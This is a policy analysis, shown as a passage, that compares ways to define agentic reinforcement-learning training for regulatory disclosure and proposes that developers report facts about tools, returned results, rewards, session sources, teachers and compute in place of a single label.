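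- **A merged stage.** One GRPO stage combines mathematics, general requests and long tasks with tools, as in DeepSeek-V3.2.
- **Distillation from an agent-trained teacher.** A student writes single responses without tools and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

Under the first five definitions, training counts as agentic if:

- the developer used PPO, GRPO or another listed reinforcement learning algorithm;
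- a program or fixed rule supplied any of the reward;
- the developer calls the stage agentic;
- a rollout has more than one turn; or
- results from an environment return to the model during a rollout.

Under the sixth option, the developer reports a list of facts instead of a label. In the table, bold marks an answer that misses the aim or that honest readers could dispute.

| Case | Aim | Algorithm | Source of reward | Stage name | Turns | Returned results | What a list of facts would show |
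|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on single replies | No | **Yes** | No | No | No | No | Preference model, no tools |
| DPO on checked mathematics | No | No | **Yes** | No | No | No | Answer checker, no tools |
| Text-only GRPO on mathematics | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Varies** | No | No | Answer checker, no tools |
| GRPO with an interpreter | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Varies** | **Varies** | Yes | Interpreter, with output returned before the answer |
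| Code tests run only for reward | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Varies** | No | No | Tests run after the model's last output |
| DPO on recorded agent sessions | Yes | **No** | **Varies** | **Varies** | **Varies** | **Varies** | Search tool, with sessions recorded before the stage |
| Merged stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Varies** | **Varies** | Yes | A separate entry for each group of tasks |
| Distillation from an agent-trained teacher | Yes | **Varies** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** | The teacher's name and training |

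The definition based on returned results classifies six cases correctly, the one based on the number of turns four, those based on the algorithm and the source of reward three each, and the one based on the stage name two. These totals depend on the choice of cases, so the reasons for the failures matter more.

### Why names of methods fail

Defining each category by its algorithm looks like the most precise option. Schuett rates definitions based on technical approaches as precise because people can easily find out which approach a system uses, but he thinks that, used alone, they cover both too much and too little.

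The precision has weakened since developers adopted newer methods such as GRPO and DPO. Schuett's example is a definition of reinforcement learning from a 2018 textbook, which predates both methods. In that definition, a system uses reward signals to learn a policy that maximizes a value function, which gives the reward the system can expect from each situation. GRPO drops the network that PPO uses to estimate the value function, so a strict reader could say that GRPO falls outside the definition. Another could reply that GRPO still maximizes expected reward, even without a network to estimate it. DPO receives no reward signal during training, but its loss comes from an objective that includes a reward.

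Listing algorithms by name would avoid this dispute, but a list cannot separate cases that use the same algorithm. Both mathematics cases, with and without the interpreter, use GRPO. A drafter might leave DPO off the list because, as Truong and colleagues observe, standard preference optimization was designed to compare single outputs. The rule would then miss DPO on recorded agent sessions. Adding DPO would cover that case, but it would also cover DPO on checked mathematics.

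The source of the reward fails as a definition for a similar reason, since the same answer checker is used in both mathematics cases. The timing of the reward doesn't help either. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a way to assign credit within long agent sessions, notes that a verifiable reward usually arrives only after the rollout is complete. This applies to a single answer as well as to a session with dozens of tool calls.

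The developer's name for a stage is easy to look up, but a rule that relied on it would treat similar training differently, as with Z.ai's and DeepSeek's training on mathematics with tools. Researchers also disagree about what counts as agentic. *ToolVerse* (2026) compares agentic RL methods and includes two that train mathematical reasoning with a single code tool. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Relax training software, use a broader definition that includes models that repeatedly refine their own chain of thought. A developer who followed it could honestly declare text-only mathematics as agentic.

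Relying on the developer's label also lets a company decide for itself whether the rule applies, and if the term is vague enough, the company can sincerely reach the answer that suits it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared at the governor's request, cites an earlier AI law in New York that gave companies the same discretion. Research on that law found widespread "null compliance".

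Vague terms can become precise if the people who use them agree on a meaning. Diver points out that "unreasonable risk" would be as clear as an age limit if everyone in aviation understood it to mean "older than 60". A standards body could likewise give "agentic RL" a fixed meaning, but its members would first have to decide how to treat interpreters, recorded sessions and teachers, which is the same problem the rule's drafters face.

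### Three ways to count a turn

A definition based on the number of turns seems closer to the regulator's concern, and it correctly excludes the four cases in which the model writes one response and stops. But researchers count turns in different ways.

- In *CM2* (2026), a turn begins with a user's request and lasts until the agent's final reply to it. Each tool call, tool result and reply is a step within the turn.
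- In *TopoCurate* (2026), a turn consists of the agent's reasoning, one tool action and the resulting observation.
- In *SAPO* (2026), each turn is one action by the model, followed by the environment's response.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to change a flight. The agent makes three tool calls and replies. The customer then asks for a refund, and the agent makes one more call and replies again. This conversation has two turns by *CM2*'s definition and four by *TopoCurate*'s, one for each tool call. It has six by *SAPO*'s definition, because the two replies also count as actions.

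A coding agent that receives one request and runs forty commands before replying has completed a single turn under *CM2*'s definition, so a rule that covered only training with "more than one turn" would exclude it. Much of a merged stage could fall outside the rule for the same reason. Under *SAPO*'s definition, a developer would have to declare even one use of a calculator, because the model acts once to call the calculator and again to answer.

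A regulator could fix the meaning by counting returns, the times new information reaches the model before it continues. The flight conversation would have five returns: four tool results and the customer's second message. This count doesn't depend on how an engineer groups exchanges into turns. A "more than one" threshold would no longer make sense, though, because the model can act on what it has learned after a single return.

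### Results that return to the model

The returned-information test separates the two GRPO runs on mathematics and excludes code tests run only for reward, which method names can't do. It is also fairly precise. Methods for training models to reason with tools, such as *E3-TIR* (2026), already mask what the environment returned, so an engineer can usually apply the test from the training data without deciding whether the model was behaving autonomously.

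This definition fails in some cases because the words "during a rollout" are ambiguous. If DPO trains on recorded agent sessions, one reader could say "no" because the model acted before the DPO stage began, while another could say "yes" because those sessions are the rollouts DPO learns from. A drafter can settle this by making the definition cover any session that supplied text for training, regardless of when it took place or which model took part.

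That wording would need a limit, or it would apply to nearly every language model. Pre-training text from the web includes forum posts in which people paste commands and their output, and it probably now includes some agents' sessions. The drafter could restrict the rule to sessions that the developer generated, bought or selected to train the model to act. The rule would then depend on the developer's purpose, which the developer's account of how it built the dataset would normally show.

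Distillation is a harder case. In the example, the student writes single responses and sees no tool results, so the test gives "no" even though the teacher was trained as an agent. If the student used tools during distillation, the answer would change to "yes", but the regulator still wouldn't learn about the rewards that shaped the teacher.

The drafter could extend the definition to any model whose teacher had agentic training, but the teacher may have had a teacher too. A company that fine-tunes a model on sessions from another company's product can also name the product and describe the sessions, but it usually can't say how the other company trained its model, so a yes-or-no question would force it to guess. It would be more useful to have the company name the teacher and say what it knows about the teacher's training, especially if the other company had filed its own declaration.

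### A list of facts in place of a label

A single question works for most cases, but the regulator has to keep adding exceptions to the definition. The regulator could instead collect the facts separately.

| Item | Question for the developer | Supporting record |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What could the model call, read, change or talk to during a rollout? | Tool and environment settings |
| Returned results | How many times could new information reach the model before it finished, and how many times did it usually do so? | Rollout settings and stored rollouts |
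| Reward | What scored the rollout, and did the score depend on the final result? | Reward code and instructions to any judge |
| Source of the sessions | Who or what produced the text, and when? | Dataset records |
| Teachers | Which models supplied examples or probabilities, and what does the developer know about their training? | Distillation settings and the teachers' own declarations |
| Compute | How much went to each group of tasks, and how did the developer measure it? | Logs of chip use |

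The first two items separate the mathematics run with an interpreter from the text-only run. When code tests are used only to compute the reward, the developer would list a sandbox but report that no results reached the model. The fourth item covers recorded sessions, and the fifth covers distillation. For a merged stage, the developer would complete the list for each group of tasks without having to choose one name for the whole stage.

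Engineers must set many of these values before a run can start. Zhu and colleagues, for example, include a maximum number of turns in their formal description of multi-turn training. The compute total and the usual number of results are known only after the run ends. *The California Report* recommends that policymakers consider when a quantity becomes measurable, so a regulator could collect the planned settings before a large run and the totals afterward.

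*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) already scores companies on whether they disclose the capabilities or tasks they optimized for in post-training, and whether they name the models that their own model derives from. These are good starting points, but a developer could fully answer the first with "coding", which wouldn't distinguish writing one program from forty rounds of editing and testing.

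The regulator may still need a yes or no, for example to decide which developers must have a safety plan approved. It could apply its own criterion to the reported facts. It might require an approved plan only if tool results reached the model in at least 10,000 rollouts and the reward depended on how each session ended. Schuett recommends combining several elements like this, because a combination can target a risk more closely than one technical term. If the criterion worked badly, the regulator could change it without asking every developer to reinterpret a label.

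The main weakness of the list is that it takes more work to use, as Diver found with the tables for pilots. Its terms can also be ambiguous. For example, one engineer might call an answer checker a tool, and another might not. The question in the table reduces this problem because it covers only tools available to the model, but a regulator should still try the form on a few engineers before making it compulsory.

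### Why a share of training is hard to state

A regulator might not care if a developer included a few tool-using tasks in a long stage of mathematics training. A rule could allow for this with a threshold, such as covering only stages where agent tasks make up at least 25% of the training. But that share would depend on what the developer counted, as does the main kind of training in a stage, and tool output complicates the count further.

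A hypothetical training stage has 10,000 agent tasks and 90,000 other tasks, each attempted once. In each agent task, the model writes 10,000 tokens and reads 30,000 tokens of tool output. In each of the other tasks, it writes 5,000 tokens. The prompts are short enough to ignore.

| What the developer counts | Agent tasks | Other tasks | Agent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
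| Tokens the model wrote | 100 million | 450 million | 18% |
| All tokens in the rollouts | 400 million | 450 million | 47% |

Measuring compute would give a figure close to the last row, because the chips also have to process masked tool output, both when the model reads it and during the update. The agent share of compute would probably be somewhat above 47%, because attention in most models takes more compute per token in longer texts. The same stage could therefore fall well below or well above a 25% threshold, depending on the measure.

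The token share also depends on the number of attempts at each task. If the developer ran twice as many attempts at each agent task as at each of the other tasks, agent tasks' share of the tokens the model wrote would rise from 18% to 31%, while their share of tasks would stay at 10%.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* discloses more about its agent tasks than most papers do, but not enough to compute any of these shares for its merged stage. It gives the number of agent tasks but not the number of reasoning or general requests, and it doesn't break down tokens or compute by task type. It reports that the post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. If the figure were exactly 10% and agent tasks took half of that budget, they would make up 50% of post-training but only about 4.5% of all training. A rule with a threshold would therefore also have to specify the total against which the share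 is measured.

DeepSeek trained specialist models in six fields, three of them agentic. That training helped produce the final model but wasn't part of the merged stage. DeepSeek also excluded some low-scoring rollouts from the update when the model had changed too much since generating them. Generating those rollouts used compute, but the model didn't learn from them. An honest developer could also choose whether to include the specialist training and whether to include the excluded rollouts.

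A regulator could settle these questions with detailed accounting rules, but the exact percentage would still mean little. *The California Report* observes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds divide cases sharply, and nothing suggests that a model becomes different in kind when agent tasks reach 25% of its training. The share of agent tasks also falls when a developer adds mathematics to a training stage, even though the model has had just as much practice with tools.

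The number of rollouts in which the model received results would be a better main figure, because unrelated training doesn't affect it. Developers could report it in broad bands, such as below 10,000, 10,000 to a million, and above a million. Even a low number may matter, since one version of Kimi-Dev became a capable agent after training on relatively few recorded sessions. The regulator could still collect compute figures if each developer explained how it had counted compute.

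### Logs that could support the answers

A declaration is more useful if someone can check it. *The California Report* lists external verifiability among the things to consider when choosing a threshold, along with whether people agree on how to measure the quantity. Some developers already keep detailed logs for engineering reasons.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once for training and testing agents. The platform keeps an ordered log of every command and its result for each sandbox. DeepSeek needs this log mainly because its scheduler can pause a training job at any time to free chips for more urgent work. When the job resumes, the platform supplies the saved results of commands that have already finished. Running them again would waste time and could cause errors, for example if a command tried to delete a file it had already deleted.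 The log also lets DeepSeek trace the origin of each change and replay old sessions.

Another part of the system saves each token as soon as the model writes it, so the model can continue from the saved text after an interruption. Starting again would bias the training toward short responses, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write less.

If the sandbox log and the token log both recorded times and a shared session number, an inspector could tell an agent that reads test results from a model whose program is tested after it has stopped. The sandbox log alone would not be enough because it would contain test results in both cases, and the token log alone would show what the model wrote but not necessarily what prompted it. A test result at 10:03 followed by more of the model's tokens at 10:04 would suggest that the model had continued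 after receiving the result. If the model's last token came before the test, the result could only have affected the reward. The stored training sequence would confirm whether the result was in the text the model read.

A web search may go to an outside service without passing through a sandbox, so the developer would still need a log from the search tool. The same platform also runs evaluations, so the developer would have to label each log with the training run it belonged to. A rule would also have to set how long to keep records, because engineers may delete them once a run has finished.

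Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle if the regulator wants only text. Suppose DeepSeek made 16 attempts at each of its 85,267 agent tasks, with 40,000 tokens per attempt. That would be about 55 billion tokens, or roughly 220 gigabytes at four bytes per token, which would fit on a laptop. At the same length, the 100 million rollouts in Beam's agentic run would take about 16 terabytes, or a few ordinary hard drives. Complete copies of the sandboxes would be far larger, but a regulator could ask for a small sample.

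### Objections and replies

A list of tools, rewards and teachers could reveal trade secrets and help competitors copy a recipe. *The California Report* replies that disclosing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that companies can give sensitive information to the government alone if it has good security. The open recipes from DeepSeek, Z.ai and others suggest that general facts about tools and rewards are no longer very secret. The objection is stronger for the exact mix of tasks, which companies that don't publish their recipes may regard as a major advantage. Reporting in broad bands and filing confidentially would reduce that risk but would also prevent outside researchers from checking the declarations.

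**The burden of reporting.** A complete account of DeepSeek-V4 would list more than twenty stages for its teachers alone. Developers also run many experiments that never contribute to a product. *The California Report* notes that companies already produce much of the information they would disclose, and that a government can reduce the burden by avoiding duplicate requests. A regulator could also limit the rule to runs that supplied weights, examples or probabilities to a released model, and let developers group stages with identical answers. Reporting would still be harder for small developers than for large ones, which may justify exempting small runs.

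**Compelled speech.** In the United States, companies might challenge a disclosure rule under the First Amendment. According to *The California Report*, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is not unduly burdensome. This favors a list of facts, such as whether a model received test results during a rollout. A company could reasonably object to having to call its product "agentic". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that EU law treats an agent as a system, not a model, so the word also causes a legal difficulty in Europe.

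A definition that lists techniques can go out of date. The draft EU AI Act defined AI partly through a list of techniques in an annex, and *AI as a challenge for legal regulation* (2023) reports that some proposed amendments would have deleted the list. Schuett says that whether developers will keep using today's techniques is highly uncertain, and that broader definitions last longer but are less precise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of pre-training compute, which early rules relied on and which turned out to be a poor proxy. It argues that lawmakers should be able to change any threshold they write into law.

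Some items in the list should last longer than others. Questions about particular algorithms could be out of date within a year or two. Asking whether new information reached the model before it finished would have made sense for the web-browsing system of 2021, and it makes sense for today's coding agents. That question could still become outdated, for example if developers began to train models continuously while people used them, because a rollout would then have no clear end. *The California Report* recommends that policymakers be able to replace a measure altogether as well as adjust its value. An agency could review the questions on a declaration form every year and include a space for training that none of them describes.
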